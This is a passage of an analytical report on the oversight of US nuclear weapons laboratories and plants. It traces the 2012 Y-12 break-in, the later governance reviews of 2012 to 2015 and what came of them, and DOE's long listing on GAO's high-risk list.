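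Field staff took the more restrictive view of their role. Air Force Brigadier General Sandra Finan, who led NNSA's security task force after the break-in, told a House panel that staff were "not really to interact with the contractor in executing security duties," Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Her written statement appears in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), the record of a March hearing. According to Finan, security staff came to believe that "eyes on, hands off" barred them from testing the operators' performance themselves. Most federal assessment then consisted of reading documents the operators had written.

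### The night of July 28

Y-12, in Oak Ridge, is a weapons plant, but NNSA oversees it through the same kind of management and operating contract it uses for its laboratories. In 2012 the operator was B&W Y-12, and a separate contractor, WSI-Oak Ridge, supplied the guards. The plant's security budget that year was about $150 million. Gregory Friedman, DOE's inspector general, called Y-12 the department's "Fort Knox" in testimony that September, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013).

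At about 4:20 on a Saturday morning, Sister Megan Rice, an 82-year-old Catholic nun, and two men were cutting their way toward the Highly Enriched Uranium Materials Facility. They had passed an outer boundary fence without sensors. Three more fences, with sensors and cameras, surrounded the building. The guards knew immediately that alarms had gone off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. Squirrels and other animals set off the alarms so often that Friedman thought the guards had grown numb to them.

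The most detailed public account of the guards' response is the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), published a month after the break-in. A fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature, which the inquiry does not identify, would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the fenced zone, but it was broken. Neither security nor maintenance staff knew how long it had been broken, because routine tests checked only that it was sending a signal.

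An officer posted inside the building, beside the point of entry, scanned the area with a movable camera. The rules allowed such a camera for checking alarms only if it was locked in position, because an intruder could watch it turn and stay out of view. The camera picked up the intruders, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. When guards heard hammering on the outer wall, they assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often arrived in the dark without notice. The three protesters had time to hang banners, paint messages and splash human blood on the building.

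The first officer to reach them stayed in his patrol car, taking a supervisor's call on a cell phone. He told investigators that he did not notice the three until they walked up and surrendered. He then got out but did not draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them wander about and take things from their backpacks. A supervisor finally took control, and the plant went into lockdown. DOE classified how long this took.

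### What the managers already knew

Federal officials and the operator's managers both received a daily report of every piece of degraded security equipment at Y-12. The backlog of repairs had been growing, yet neither group had worked out whether the failures, taken together, left part of the site exposed. When the inspector general's staff asked federal officials at the site why they had not acted, the officials said that under the new governance system they "could no longer intervene" as long as the operator had identified the fault and put a compensatory measure in place. The measure was usually to send an officer to look when a device could not show what had set off an alarm. One official added that staff had been instructed not to evaluate or report on "how" the operator worked, but to make sure the mission got done.

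DOE required repairs of critical security equipment to begin within 24 hours, but NNSA's policy set no deadline, which made delay easier. Y-12 did not classify its cameras as critical, although Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, did. Within a day of the break-in, Y-12's managers had reclassified the cameras and begun repairs on critical equipment, so they could have taken both steps earlier without any change in the law or the contract.

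Loose oversight was one of several causes. An $85 million project to install new security equipment had drawn away maintenance workers, leaving fewer people to repair the old equipment. In December 2011, headquarters had told the plant to plan for less security funding, and the guard contractor responded by ending nightly patrols inside the site and reducing roving patrols. Responsibility was also divided, because the operator ran the cameras and alarms but had no authority over the guards. The guard contractor had raised many concerns about the new equipment, but the project manager postponed dealing with many of them.

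Headquarters received much more favorable reports. The site office's quarterly reports, which drew on the contractors' self-assessments, had described the security systems as performing well since at least 2010. Representative Loretta Sanchez noted in the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013) that NNSA rated the operator's security work as excellent for fiscal year 2011 and paid it $51 million in incentive fees for the year. Yet government investigators had warned NNSA and the plant's managers of lax security, including broken cameras, at least two years before the break-in, according to a Washington Post story summarized in the watchdog group POGO's *'Extensive' Oversight of Nuclear Weapons Facilities Not Such a Bad Idea*.

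In its comments on the inquiry, NNSA cited one piece of independent evidence in its favor, a May 2012 assessment by the Office of Health, Safety and Security that had found a high probability that Y-12's systems would detect intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this but replied that the assessment had covered only the alarms. The alarms did detect the protesters, but the response failed.

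### A leaked test and a wider audit

After the break-in, DOE sent inspectors from the Office of Health, Safety and Security to examine Y-12's guards. At about 11 p.m. on August 29, one inspector found a copy of the next day's written test, with the answers, in the patrol vehicle of the guard official escorting him. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012), issued that October, traces how it got there. The inspectors had emailed the test to NNSA's local office and to the operator, asking them to check it for accuracy. The operator forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor. It then reached an officer who described the questions at a daily meeting and sent them to the shift captains as a study aid. Some captains passed the test down to the people due to take it.

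The guard contractor's staff all denied intending to cheat. Investigators had no direct evidence of intent but doubted the denials, partly because the document was clearly marked as a test. One officer had warned in an email that it "would not be a good idea" for a guard to have the questions in hand during an audit. The contractor later fired him over his account of how an altered version of that email got into its files.

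The inspector general linked the leak to NNSA's governance approach. NNSA's security official at the site had also received the test, but said it was not his role to comment on it. The inspectors said that federal security officials often knew too little about guard operations to check such a test, and that "eyes on, hands off" made it necessary to send test materials to the contractors. NNSA disagreed that its approach had contributed to the leak. It blamed a contractor official for abusing the position of "trusted agent," a person allowed to see test materials in advance. It also asked the inspector general to revise the recommendation about governance, but he refused.

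NNSA had a point about the immediate cause, because a federal official who reviewed the test would not have stopped a careless contractor from forwarding it. But inspectors had to show the test to the company they were testing because it understood the work better than NNSA's own staff, and giving those staff more power to intervene would not have improved their understanding.

Friedman's office had been examining NNSA's governance since January 2011, well before the break-in. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance* (2013), published that February, reported that after at least five years of effort, NNSA and its operators had not finished building the assurance systems on which the approach depended. The auditors were most troubled that federal employees had known of problems but thought the approach barred them from intervening.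 Yet NNSA had said it would keep transactional oversight for nuclear and high-hazard work, including at Y-12. The auditors also found weak self-assessments of safety at Sandia, but no material problems with the assurance system in Nevada. NNSA generally agreed with their conclusions this time.

### The fight in Congress

Two months before the break-in, the House had passed a defense authorization bill, H.R. 4310, that would have moved NNSA further toward replacing transactional oversight with performance-based oversight. It would also have curtailed the Secretary of Energy's authority over the NNSA administrator, given a council of laboratory directors direct access to the administrator, and reduced some powers of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Deputy Secretary Daniel Poneman agreed at the September 2012 hearing that a future administrator could use the bill to lower safety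 and security requirements.

With Sister Rice in the audience, Representative Henry Waxman said it made no sense to weaken oversight after what she had done. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Cliff Stearns, also criticized the bill. Mark Gaffigan of GAO testified that his office had seen problems from ineffective oversight but never from excessive oversight. Friedman agreed that oversight should not be overly burdensome but thought the bill went too far. He had found no evidence that unreasonable oversight had caused the problems his office investigated. Representative Diana DeGette asked both men whether burdensome oversight had let the protesters in, and both said no.

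That answer was true, but the bill's supporters were complaining about delay and cost, and a break-in was not evidence for or against those complaints.

At a House Armed Services hearing the next day, Michael Turner, who chaired the subcommittee on nuclear weapons, drew a different lesson. He said there had been "plenty of paperwork," but officials had neither recognized the problems nor acted on them. He also argued that creating NNSA had not fixed the security and management problems that led Congress to create it.

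House and Senate negotiators left the House's governance provisions out of the final law, but they also rejected the existing system. They replied to its defenders that a deeply bureaucratic system had not prevented the breach either. The status quo "is not working and must not be continued," they wrote, in a passage that a member later quoted at a House hearing. The law created an advisory panel to propose a better system.

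In March 2013 DeGette described the pattern she had seen in almost two decades on the committee. After an incident, NNSA responds aggressively. Time passes without another one, the laboratories complain about paperwork, the department relaxes its rules, and something else goes wrong. DeGette blamed the relaxation of rules for the incidents. The laboratory commission later described another part of the same cycle when it blamed such incidents for the growth of rules.

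### Was the idea wrong?

Investigators and members of Congress offered three explanations for the failure of "eyes on, hands off" at Y-12. Some thought the idea itself was wrong, at least for security. Others thought NNSA had carried it out badly, or field officials had misunderstood how much authority they still had.

The case against the idea is strongest for security. In Kansas City, officials could measure a finished part against its specification. At Y-12, the main goal was to keep anyone from reaching the uranium, and nothing like the break-in of July 2012, when intruders got through three fences and painted a wall, had happened there before. An official who judged the plant by results alone would have rated it highly until that night, as NNSA did. Finan's task force concluded that telling operators "what" to achieve but not "how" might suit other fields but did not work for security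 programs. This objection is much weaker for payroll or purchasing, where failures are more common and easier to reverse.

The misunderstanding was real, but the officials who described it had reason to emphasize it, since investigators were asking why they had done nothing. The August inquiry cites no written order forbidding them to act, and the new approach did not repeal the contracting officer's power to stop dangerous work. Still, Finan's team heard similar accounts across NNSA's security organization, and the independent inspectors also cited "eyes on, hands off" to explain their handling of the test. If staff at several sites misread a policy in the same way, those who wrote it share the blame. NNSA's leaders apparently either did not notice that field officials had stopped intervening or did not correct them.

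Bad execution explains more of what happened than any other cause. NNSA reduced its checks before it had built anything reliable to replace them. According to Finan's statement, the headquarters office responsible for assessing security performance had three full-time federal employees, who mostly reviewed paperwork. Field staff typically shadowed the operator's assessors or read their reports, and some had begun defending "their" contractors. Headquarters and the field offices both claimed authority over security, so it was unclear who should have demanded the repairs.

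The officials at Y-12 also failed to do the monitoring that "eyes on, hands off" had left to them. Even under the strictest reading of the policy, they could have added up the broken equipment in the daily reports and told headquarters what it meant. Tim Murphy, who chaired the March 2013 hearing, said the reforms might have turned the approach into "eyes closed, hands off."

Closer control would probably have got the camera fixed, but the earlier record gives little reason to think it would have solved NNSA's wider problems. Stearns cited GAO's count of 57 security incidents at Los Alamos in one five-year period after September 2001. More than half involved a confirmed or suspected release of data that posed the most serious level of threat. Most of that period came before the Kansas City pilot. Finan's team found that its conclusions closely resembled those of many earlier reviews.

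After the break-in, NNSA began to restore DOE's security directives in its contracts, but it did not give up on "eyes on, hands off". A senior official told GAO that assurance systems should now enable federal oversight instead of replacing it. In August 2014, the agency's new head, Frank Klotz, said he planned to revive wider use of the Kansas City model, Bradley and Jacobson (2014) reported in *NNSA*.

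## What did the reviews of 2012 to 2015 recommend, and was it done?

Five bodies reviewed DOE's oversight between 2012 and 2015, including the advisory panel that Congress created after the Y-12 break-in. Two studied the weapons program and three studied the laboratories as a whole. All five wanted DOE to approve fewer individual actions and pay more attention to results. They disagreed about where the weapons agency belonged and how far officials should rely on what a site reported about itself. DOE adopted many of the smaller proposals by the end of 2016, but it barely tried the most important one, a yearly agreement that would give a laboratory more freedom in exchange for openness.

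### The weapons laboratories

In 2004, Congress required DOE to open the contracts for Los Alamos and Livermore to competition. The University of California had run both laboratories for decades. New companies, whose owners included the university and the engineering firm Bechtel, took over in 2006 and 2007. Some employees then complained that morale and the quality of research were falling, and many of them blamed the new contracts. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2010, Congress told NNSA to commission a study of science and its management at the three weapons laboratories. The study was done by the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, which advise the government on science.

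The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), whose findings first came out in February 2012, largely cleared the new contracts of blame for frustrations at the laboratories. The study committee interviewed officials, visited each laboratory, and held public sessions at Los Alamos and Livermore that managers agreed not to attend. The contracts cost more, because of higher fees, pension obligations and, at Los Alamos, state taxes, but they contained very little about how to manage research. The committee thought many of the frustrations came either from practices the laboratories could change themselves or from policies set at levels above the laboratories.

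The committee's report called the relationship between NNSA and the laboratories "broken." Headquarters had recently tried to overrule a laboratory's scientific judgment about how to carry out a task, and a congressional report had then opposed the order. Mid-level disputes with a field office could reach the laboratory director because nobody knew who had the authority to settle them. Some experiments required so much procedure beforehand that the committee saw a general bias against experimental work.

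Laboratory staff also told the committee that NNSA officials who professed "eyes on, hands off" still intervened in operations, whereas field officials at Y-12 took the policy to mean that they should not intervene. The laboratory staff wanted less interference, so they were no more impartial than the Y-12 officials.

The committee proposed that NNSA and each laboratory write down who was responsible for what, and that NNSA report to Congress every year for five years on whether they were keeping to it. It also urged NNSA, Congress and the laboratories to recognize that safety and security systems had improved to the point where they "no longer need special attention." But five months later the three protesters reached the uranium building at Y-12. Y-12 is a plant and was outside the study, so the break-in did not refute the committee. However, NNSA had been just as confident about Y-12,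 and interviews and site visits like the committee's would not have revealed how slowly its guards would respond.

The panel Congress set up after the break-in had a broader task: to examine the whole nuclear weapons program and consider alternatives. Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded US nuclear forces, co-chaired the 12-member panel. At a hearing recorded by the U.S. House of Representatives, a member asked them for solutions that did not depend on personalities. In March 2014 the co-chairs said that the "NNSA experiment" in semi-autonomy, as the government had carried it out, had failed, according to Nextgov's *U.S. Nuclear Security Agency Has 'Failed,' Advisory Panel Says* (2014). The panel delivered its final report that November.

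Augustine (2016) and Mies (2016) later summarized the report for a House subcommittee, in statements both titled *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel on the Governance of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*. Augustine described the panel's work, and Mies went through its 19 recommendations. The panel thought that presidents and Congress had lost interest in nuclear weapons after the Cold War. It also thought NNSA's semi-autonomy could never have worked, because the weapons program took more than 40 percent of DOE's budget and the Secretary had to certify personally to the president each year that the weapons were safe and would work. No Secretary with that duty could be expected to leave the program alone, so DOE kept its own staff for matters that NNSA's staff also handled, and operators had to deal with both.

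The panel rejected making NNSA fully independent and recommended replacing it with an Office of Nuclear Security inside DOE. The Secretary would set policy, and a director serving at least six years would have full authority to carry it out. DOE would become the Department of Energy and Nuclear Security. Mies told the subcommittee that Congress had been naive to think it could legislate a lasting solution by creating NNSA without changing the department's culture. The same doubt applies to the panel's plan to reorganize the agency again, although most of its other recommendations concerned management and staff.

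### The laboratories as a whole

The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that advises on how to run government, reviewed the laboratories for the House and Senate appropriations committees. It had to address complaints that DOE was too lenient with operators and that it was too strict. Committee staff were unhappy that DOE had paid operators nearly their whole fee on major projects that they thought had fallen short. The laboratory directors had sent the Secretary of Energy a list of 20 policies and practices that they considered burdensome.

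DOE and the directors counted 19 of the 20 items as resolved by January 2013, when the National Academy of Public Administration published *Positioning DOE's Labs for the Future*. Some laboratory officials were less satisfied and pointed out that DOE had resolved some items by deciding to do nothing.

The academy's staff interviewed officials at nine laboratories and compared DOE's methods with those of six research centers that other agencies sponsor, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory. Its panel was less critical than the National Research Council, finding that the laboratories were mostly doing their work well and that DOE was measuring the right things. It supported DOE's plan to analyze each operator's assurance system instead of checking transactions, but told officials to "trust but verify" because some systems were more mature than others. The new approach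 also required different skills, since an employee who has spent years checking compliance with each rule may not know how to judge whether a laboratory's system for finding faults works. The panel warned that new directives and a few meetings would not be enough to change that.

The panel excluded NNSA's production plants from its recommendations, in a footnote that mentions the breach at Y-12. It also asked Congress to set up an outside commission on the laboratories' future. A year later Congress ordered the review that became the laboratory commission.

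Ernest Moniz, who became Secretary of Energy in 2013, asked a task force of his advisory board to read these reviews as they came out and advise him how to respond. The task force's own report, issued in June 2015, listed six groups with a role in managing each laboratory: the director's team, the headquarters program office, the field office, the support centers, the department's inspectors and the operator. The task force wanted DOE to clarify who was responsible for what, and to try new ways of managing laboratories as "experiments" before applying them everywhere.

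The commission's final report, by Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues (2015), followed that October. TJ Glauthier, a former deputy secretary of energy, and Jared Cohon, a former university president, led the commission. It heard 85 witnesses over a year of monthly meetings, and its members and staff interviewed people at more than 100 offices in government and elsewhere. It also reviewed more than 50 earlier reports, which had repeatedly made much the same criticisms without leading to comprehensive change. The commissioners agreed unanimously on 36 recommendations.

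### How a laboratory would earn more freedom

The commission wanted the laboratories to tell DOE in advance what they planned to do and report openly on how the work was going. In return, DOE would stop approving the individual steps.

DOE and each laboratory would set out the exchange in an annual operating plan of fewer than ten pages. It would cover the main areas of work and their approximate funding, the year's priorities and milestones, work for other agencies and companies, hiring, and major building projects. As long as the laboratory followed the plan and the law, its managers could decide how to carry out the work, but they would have to discuss any opportunity outside the plan with DOE. The closest existing model was the ten-year plan that Office of Science laboratories updated annually, but it was much more detailed. The commissioners worried that DOE would turn their idea into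 another large planning exercise, and they warned emphatically against this.

They described the operating plan as a document between trusting partners, "not simply an addendum" to the contract. That would have made it hard to enforce, because a program manager could have agreed to the plan, kept demanding approvals, and still been within the contract. The plan could therefore work only if some of the trust it was supposed to create already existed.

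Laboratories that earned DOE's trust through their performance would get more freedom, and the others would remain under close control. If a laboratory broke that trust, officials could withdraw some of its authority or release its money in smaller steps, with more frequent milestones, until it improved. The penalty would match the seriousness of the failure and apply only to the laboratory responsible, which would end DOE's habit of responding to an accident at one site with a rule for all 17.

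The commission wanted laboratories to follow ordinary federal, state and national standards instead of DOE's own for work that was not nuclear, highly hazardous or classified. An electrician at Fermilab could then follow the current industry code, while plutonium handling at Los Alamos would stay under DOE's rules. The commissioners thought DOE's special requirements for personnel, business services and similar functions added little value.

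They also asked outside inspectors to make "maximum use of local assessments" from laboratories and field offices, with appropriate checks, before starting new ones. Some field offices had already cut their staff by half after operators improved their assurance systems. To make the quality of those systems more consistent, the commission proposed that laboratories review one another's systems. The Office of Science had done this at its ten laboratories.

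The commissioners recommended job rotations among headquarters, field offices and laboratories because too few headquarters officials had spent time at a site. DOE had discouraged laboratory staff from taking posts in Washington after the inspector general criticized the expense. The commissioners agreed that rotations were expensive but thought the long-term benefits were far greater. Of their proposals, this one did most to narrow the gap in knowledge between officials and operators, while operating plans and local assessments mainly help officials work despite that gap.

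### Where the reviewers disagreed

The five reviews had much in common. Three recommended replacing the award fee with a fixed fee, and several recommended that Congress and DOE divide the laboratories' funding into fewer categories. However, the reviews were not independent of one another. Augustine co-chaired the weapons panel and then sat on the laboratory commission, which drew heavily on that panel's report. The task force's job was to respond to the other reviews. Its parent body, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board, described the commission's report as a "well-told story" in *Task Force comments on the Final Report of the Commission to Review* (2016).

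Only the Augustine-Mies panel proposed changing the law on NNSA's place in the department. The commission recommended that NNSA and the other program offices adapt the Office of Science's methods of planning and review, which would need no legislation. The question was still open in February 2016, when a House subcommittee discussed putting NNSA fully back into DOE. Tabirian's *Lawmakers Revisit Advisory Panel Recommendation to Integrate NNSA Into DOE* reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Tim Murphy, repeated the finding that the reform had failed. If the Office of Science succeeded because of its managers, as the outside overseers' rankings suggest, NNSA could copy much of that success without changing its place in the department. The panel argued that NNSA's managers could not work that way while a second set of officials at DOE claimed authority over the same matters.

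The reviews also differed on safety. The National Research Council wanted NNSA and the laboratories to look for ways to reduce the cost of safety and security. The commission wanted to keep DOE's special rules for dangerous and secret work and drop many of the others. The Augustine-Mies panel would have made the new director responsible for accepting risk, with the department's other staff only advising. This would have ended an arrangement in which many officials could block a decision but few could approve one. But the director, who would have been under pressure to deliver warheads on time, would also have decided how much danger was acceptable. None of the panel's 19 recommendations revived the 1990s plan to let outside agencies regulate safety, though outside bodies such as the nuclear safety board would have remained.

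The National Academy of Public Administration was more cautious than the commission about relying on operators' own checks. It told DOE to move carefully until it knew that each operator's system could identify problems before they happened. The commission also asked for verification, but it put more weight on removing duplicate inspections. This may be partly because it had found duplication almost everywhere in the laboratories' lists of assessments.

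The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board endorsed the commission's report but criticized it for setting no deadlines and for not comparing the existing system with any very different arrangement. Congress had asked whether the laboratories were the right size, and the commission implied that they were but did not test this. The lack of comparison is a fair criticism of most of the reviews. Twenty years after the Galvin task force proposed a nonprofit corporation, the commission was asking how to make the existing contracts work as intended.

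The board also wrote that, without the Secretary's direct intervention, "bureaucratic interests greatly delay" good proposals for change. The commission wanted a standing body to track its recommendations and report to Congress as well as to DOE. The board suggested that DOE's three under secretaries form that body and report to the Secretary. The under secretaries could enforce deadlines, but they would also have been judging their own offices.

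### The case against more trust

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) thought the commission had misunderstood the problem. POGO's *Energy Lab Commission Appeals for More Trust, Less Oversight* argues that many of the recommendations would make "eyes on, hands off" permanent. According to the group's database of contractor misconduct, the three weapons laboratories had accounted for two-thirds of the financial penalties against the laboratory system over 20 years. Livermore alone had paid or owed more than $81 million. POGO also noted that Sandia had repeatedly and illegally used public money to lobby the government.

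The weapons laboratories had about 45 percent of the system's combined budget in fiscal year 2014, so their share of penalties was high even for their size. But inspectors examine them more often than the other laboratories, so they are likely to find more violations there. The figures support POGO's view that the weapons laboratories needed closer oversight than the others. They don't show that federal approval of more travel or personnel decisions would have prevented the violations.

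Senators raised similar objections when Glauthier testified before an appropriations subcommittee. Dianne Feinstein, its senior Democrat, said that asking for less oversight was a problem when cost estimates had been wrong by billions of dollars. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, asked how Glauthier could call for trust when Los Alamos had reported 76 thefts that year. Feinstein's point concerned large projects, but the National Academy of Public Administration had found that laboratories did not manage most of the troubled projects congressional staff complained about. Lankford's number is hard to interpret without the value of what was stolen or a comparison with another employer of its size, almost 10,000 people.

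POGO made its best argument about local assessments, writing that GAO and the inspector general had repeatedly exposed waste, fraud and abuse at NNSA that the agency's field offices had not. Y-12 largely supports this, because an inspector who made "maximum use" of the field office's favorable reports would have started with a false impression. But headquarters inspectors had also been reassuring about the alarms, so outside review could miss problems too.

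The commission's report had already answered some of this. The commission wrote that trust "must be earned" and could not be legislated, and it acknowledged that relations with the department differed greatly from one laboratory to another. In February 2016 the co-chairs told a House subcommittee that the relationship was less "broken" at the Office of Science's laboratories, E&E News reported. On this view, a laboratory with a bad record would have stayed under close control. POGO itself expected many of the recommendations to benefit the non-weapons laboratories.

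The recommendation on local assessments covered every laboratory, whatever its record. The recommendation to give laboratories more authority set no threshold for when a laboratory had earned it. Officials could therefore have withheld authority indefinitely from a laboratory they distrusted, or granted it too soon to one they had grown too close to.

### What changed in the first year

DOE published its formal response to the commission in February 2016. Nine months later Moniz asked the co-chairs to assess what the department had done. Glauthier (2016) replied in a letter of November 30, after he and Cohon had met officials in Washington and revisited four laboratories. The table compares some of the commission's proposals with what he reported.

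| Proposal | Position in November 2016 |
|---|---|
| Annual agreements that give laboratories more freedom | A couple of pilot projects |
| Ordinary rules in place of DOE's | A new contract at SLAC |
| More reliance on local assessments | Up to 40 percent fewer local inspections expected at one weapons laboratory; little sign of change at two other sites |
| Control of requests for data | A single contact in each headquarters program office |
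| Local decisions on conference travel | Mostly restored |
| No project-by-project approval of laboratories' own research | A pilot at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory |
| Job rotations | A new program sending headquarters staff to the field for up to a year |
| A standing body to track reform | Still under discussion |

SLAC, a laboratory in California that Stanford University runs, had gone furthest. Its new contract replaced DOE directives with Stanford's policies in areas such as personnel and cyber security. It also gave local managers more say over foreign visitors and incident reporting. The contract grew out of DOE's "evolutionary" and "revolutionary" working groups, which had looked for requirements to remove from the contracts. SLAC was a favorable place to start, much as Kansas City had been for NNSA. It does open science for the Office of Science, and Stanford is a large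 university with its own rules. Glauthier hoped that other laboratories, including the weapons laboratories, would adopt many of the new terms.

The pilot at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado was a small version of the exchange the commission had in mind. DOE and the laboratory agreed on the research areas and total funding for projects proposed by the laboratory's scientists. The laboratory then chose the projects without sending each one to DOE, and remained accountable for its choices. It could tell the winners early enough for them to start at the beginning of the fiscal year.

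Some of the other changes were less impressive than they look. DOE cut the number of directives undergoing major revision from 90 to 24 that year, which spared laboratories much disruption but did not reduce the number of directives they had to obey. One laboratory certified by an international standards body still went through DOE's traditional inspections as well as that body's. NNSA and the department each issued a policy stating that decisions belonged to the managers responsible for the work, and that field and support offices were there to help them. Glauthier thought too many people in those offices still believed they should make decisions for the laboratories.

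Glauthier was assessing his own recommendations at the request of the Secretary who was carrying them out, so his praise deserves some caution and his criticisms are more informative. He wrote that most of the changes were in planning, policy and high-level management, and he was not sure they had improved daily work. He knew of no broad effort by program offices and laboratories to agree on the year's goals so that DOE could leave more of the methods to the laboratories. Officials still had to approve spending, milestones and other operational matters.

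His greatest worry was that the next administration would reverse the progress. Much of that progress came from Moniz, who had revived the boards on which officials and laboratory staff worked together. Mies had also seen Moniz as a unique opportunity and had urged Congress to help make his changes outlast his time in office. Both men still thought that much depended on one Secretary, despite the request at the outset for solutions that did not depend on personalities. Congress was at least friendlier by then. The Senate subcommittee where Feinstein and Lankford had raised their objections included language in its 2017 spending bill supporting less transactional oversight.

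### How would NNSA know that it had succeeded?

The Augustine-Mies panel predicted that prompt action would bring measurable progress within months, and it listed 15 signs of change that should be visible within two years. Congress wanted an assessment independent of NNSA, so it had the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration form a joint panel to follow the reforms from 2016 to 2020.

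The panel's first report, in 2017, called NNSA's efforts to manage the change promising but not yet fully embedded. The panel was much more critical a year later in the National Academies' *Report 2 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2018), where it judged the implementation plan NNSA had sent Congress in December 2016 "inadequate in several dimensions." NNSA had listed activities without explaining why it had chosen them or what they should achieve. It had not measured a baseline for tracking later changes or said how anyone would know whether the reforms had succeeded.

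This failing was awkward because NNSA was adopting an outcome-based approach to judging its operators. Under that approach, an operator that reported activities but no results would have expected a poor rating. The panel listed seven things a real plan would need, including clear goals, active commitment from the most senior leaders and regular reviews against measures chosen in advance.

The panel still praised some changes. NNSA's field office managers now reported directly to the administrator. At the three sites the panel visited in 2017, they seemed able to make many decisions locally and got on well with the operators. NNSA had also begun peer reviews, in which invited visitors examined a site's assurance system and how federal officials used it. The first two took place in Nevada and at Livermore. Reviewers gave no ratings, which may have made staff more willing to discuss problems,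 and participants thought the Livermore review was significantly better run than the Nevada one. But NNSA had no measure of whether these reviews improved oversight.

By 2019 a new administrator had improved relations with the operators, which "may be reducing some transactional oversight," according to the National Academies' *Report 3 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2019). The panel said that two of the five main concerns of 2014 had lessened: weak national leadership and poor relations with the Defense Department, for which NNSA makes the weapons. It did not say the same of the troubled relationship with operators.

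The panel's final report, the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), is more positive. People at all levels of NNSA and its operators said their relationship was less adversarial and moving toward trust. In 2019 NNSA issued three documents that set out its priorities and how it expected people to work together. But the panel called the progress "fragile" and found it mostly at the upper levels of management. Scientists and engineers at the weapons laboratories were still under stress, partly because of administrative work. The National Research Council had heard similar complaints eight years earlier.

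Because NNSA had no usable plan or measures, the panel had to work largely from its own interviews and its members' experience. It therefore had much stronger evidence that people trusted each other more than that officials had stopped approving things. The panel found that NNSA had never relied on the 2016 plan either, and again asked for specific actions, deadlines and measures.

The panel advised Congress against changing NNSA's legal position within DOE. This went against the central recommendation of 2014, which Congress had never adopted. The panel preferred enforcing the roles that DOE and NNSA had already put in writing and giving the administrator a fixed term. It cited the program to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, as an example of authority that was still unclear. NNSA had let a team at Los Alamos work out how to build up pit production there, but the federal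 program manager could not settle every technical dispute, so some decisions waited for more senior officials.

The panel suggested that NNSA convene experts from inside and outside the agency to find a better contract model for its three laboratories. It also wanted NNSA to make a 2019 survey of burdensome practices annual and share the results with its sites. A yearly survey would let NNSA see whether the burden was growing or shrinking, which it could not do when it wrote its plan in 2016.

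## What does a place on the GAO high-risk list since 1990 show?

NNSA gave the National Academies no baseline for measuring its reforms, but GAO had long been assessing DOE's control of its contractors. In 1990 GAO put the department's contract management on its first high-risk list, which covers federal activities that need an overhaul or are seriously exposed to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement. Part of DOE's entry remains on the list. Four other areas on the current list, including Medicare and NASA's purchasing, also date from 1990.

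GAO's reasons for listing DOE have changed since 1990, and the entry now concerns large projects more than the daily running of laboratories. DOE's long stay on the list therefore does not prove that it cannot control its operators.

### How an area gets on and off the list

GAO updates the list every two years, at the start of each new Congress. According to GAO's *High-Risk Series* (2025), auditors consider how a failure could affect public safety, national security, the economy or an important service, and whether the agency's existing efforts to fix the problem are working. At least $1 billion must be at risk. The list had 38 areas in February 2025, and GAO had removed 29 others since 1990.

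To get off the list, an agency must meet the five criteria in GAO's *High Risk List* (2025). Its leaders must show strong commitment, and it must have the capacity (people and resources) to solve the problem. It needs an action plan that identifies root causes and solutions, including the steps GAO has recommended. It must monitor, with independent validation, whether its fixes work and last. It must also demonstrate progress. GAO rates each criterion as met, partially met or not met, and it can narrow an entry when part of an agency improves.

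Only the last criterion deals directly with results, so an agency can improve its ratings on the others before its projects get any cheaper. Because the action plan has to include GAO's recommendations, the rating also partly reflects how far the agency has accepted them.

### From "least interference" to large projects

GAO originally complained that DOE supervised its operators too little. GAO's *Department of Energy Contract Management* (1992) traced the problem to the Manhattan Project and to the "philosophy of least interference" that the Atomic Energy Commission adopted after the war. About 70 percent of DOE's management and operating contracts lacked standard clauses that other agencies used to protect the government. DOE had to reimburse operators for money and materials their employees stole, and for fines the operators incurred by breaking environmental laws. Livermore could not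 account for 10,000 of its 600,000 secret documents. In DOE's Albuquerque office, four people oversaw the finances of seven operators that received about $4.1 billion in a year.

In one case, DOE did not intervene while a subcontractor designed and built containers for transporting nuclear waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then rejected 24 of them. DOE eventually paid about $14 million for 15 acceptable containers, roughly what the operator had first agreed to pay for 52.

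Three years later, the Galvin task force accused DOE of micromanagement. Both criticisms could be true, because GAO was writing mostly about costs, inventories and subcontracts, and DOE could have neglected those while burdening scientists with approvals.

According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1994), DOE's own reform team conceded in 1994 that the department's contracting weaknesses were "significant and systemic" and made more than 45 recommendations. In 1999 GAO kept DOE on its high-risk list because the department had been slow to act on some reforms and had not carried out others.

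In January 2009 GAO removed the Office of Science from the entry because of its progress. That left NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up nuclear waste. In February 2013 GAO narrowed the entry again, to those two offices' contracts and projects of $750 million or more, because they had become better at managing smaller ones. GAO also found that DOE met three of the five criteria. Two years later DOE met only one, according to GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract Management for the National Nuclear Security Administration*.

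Part of that fall came from the narrowing, because DOE had earned its 2013 rating for progress largely through its smaller projects, which GAO then stopped counting. The large projects that remained were in trouble. In August 2014, for example, DOE added about $983 million to the cost and six years to the schedule of a plant for treating salt waste at Savannah River.

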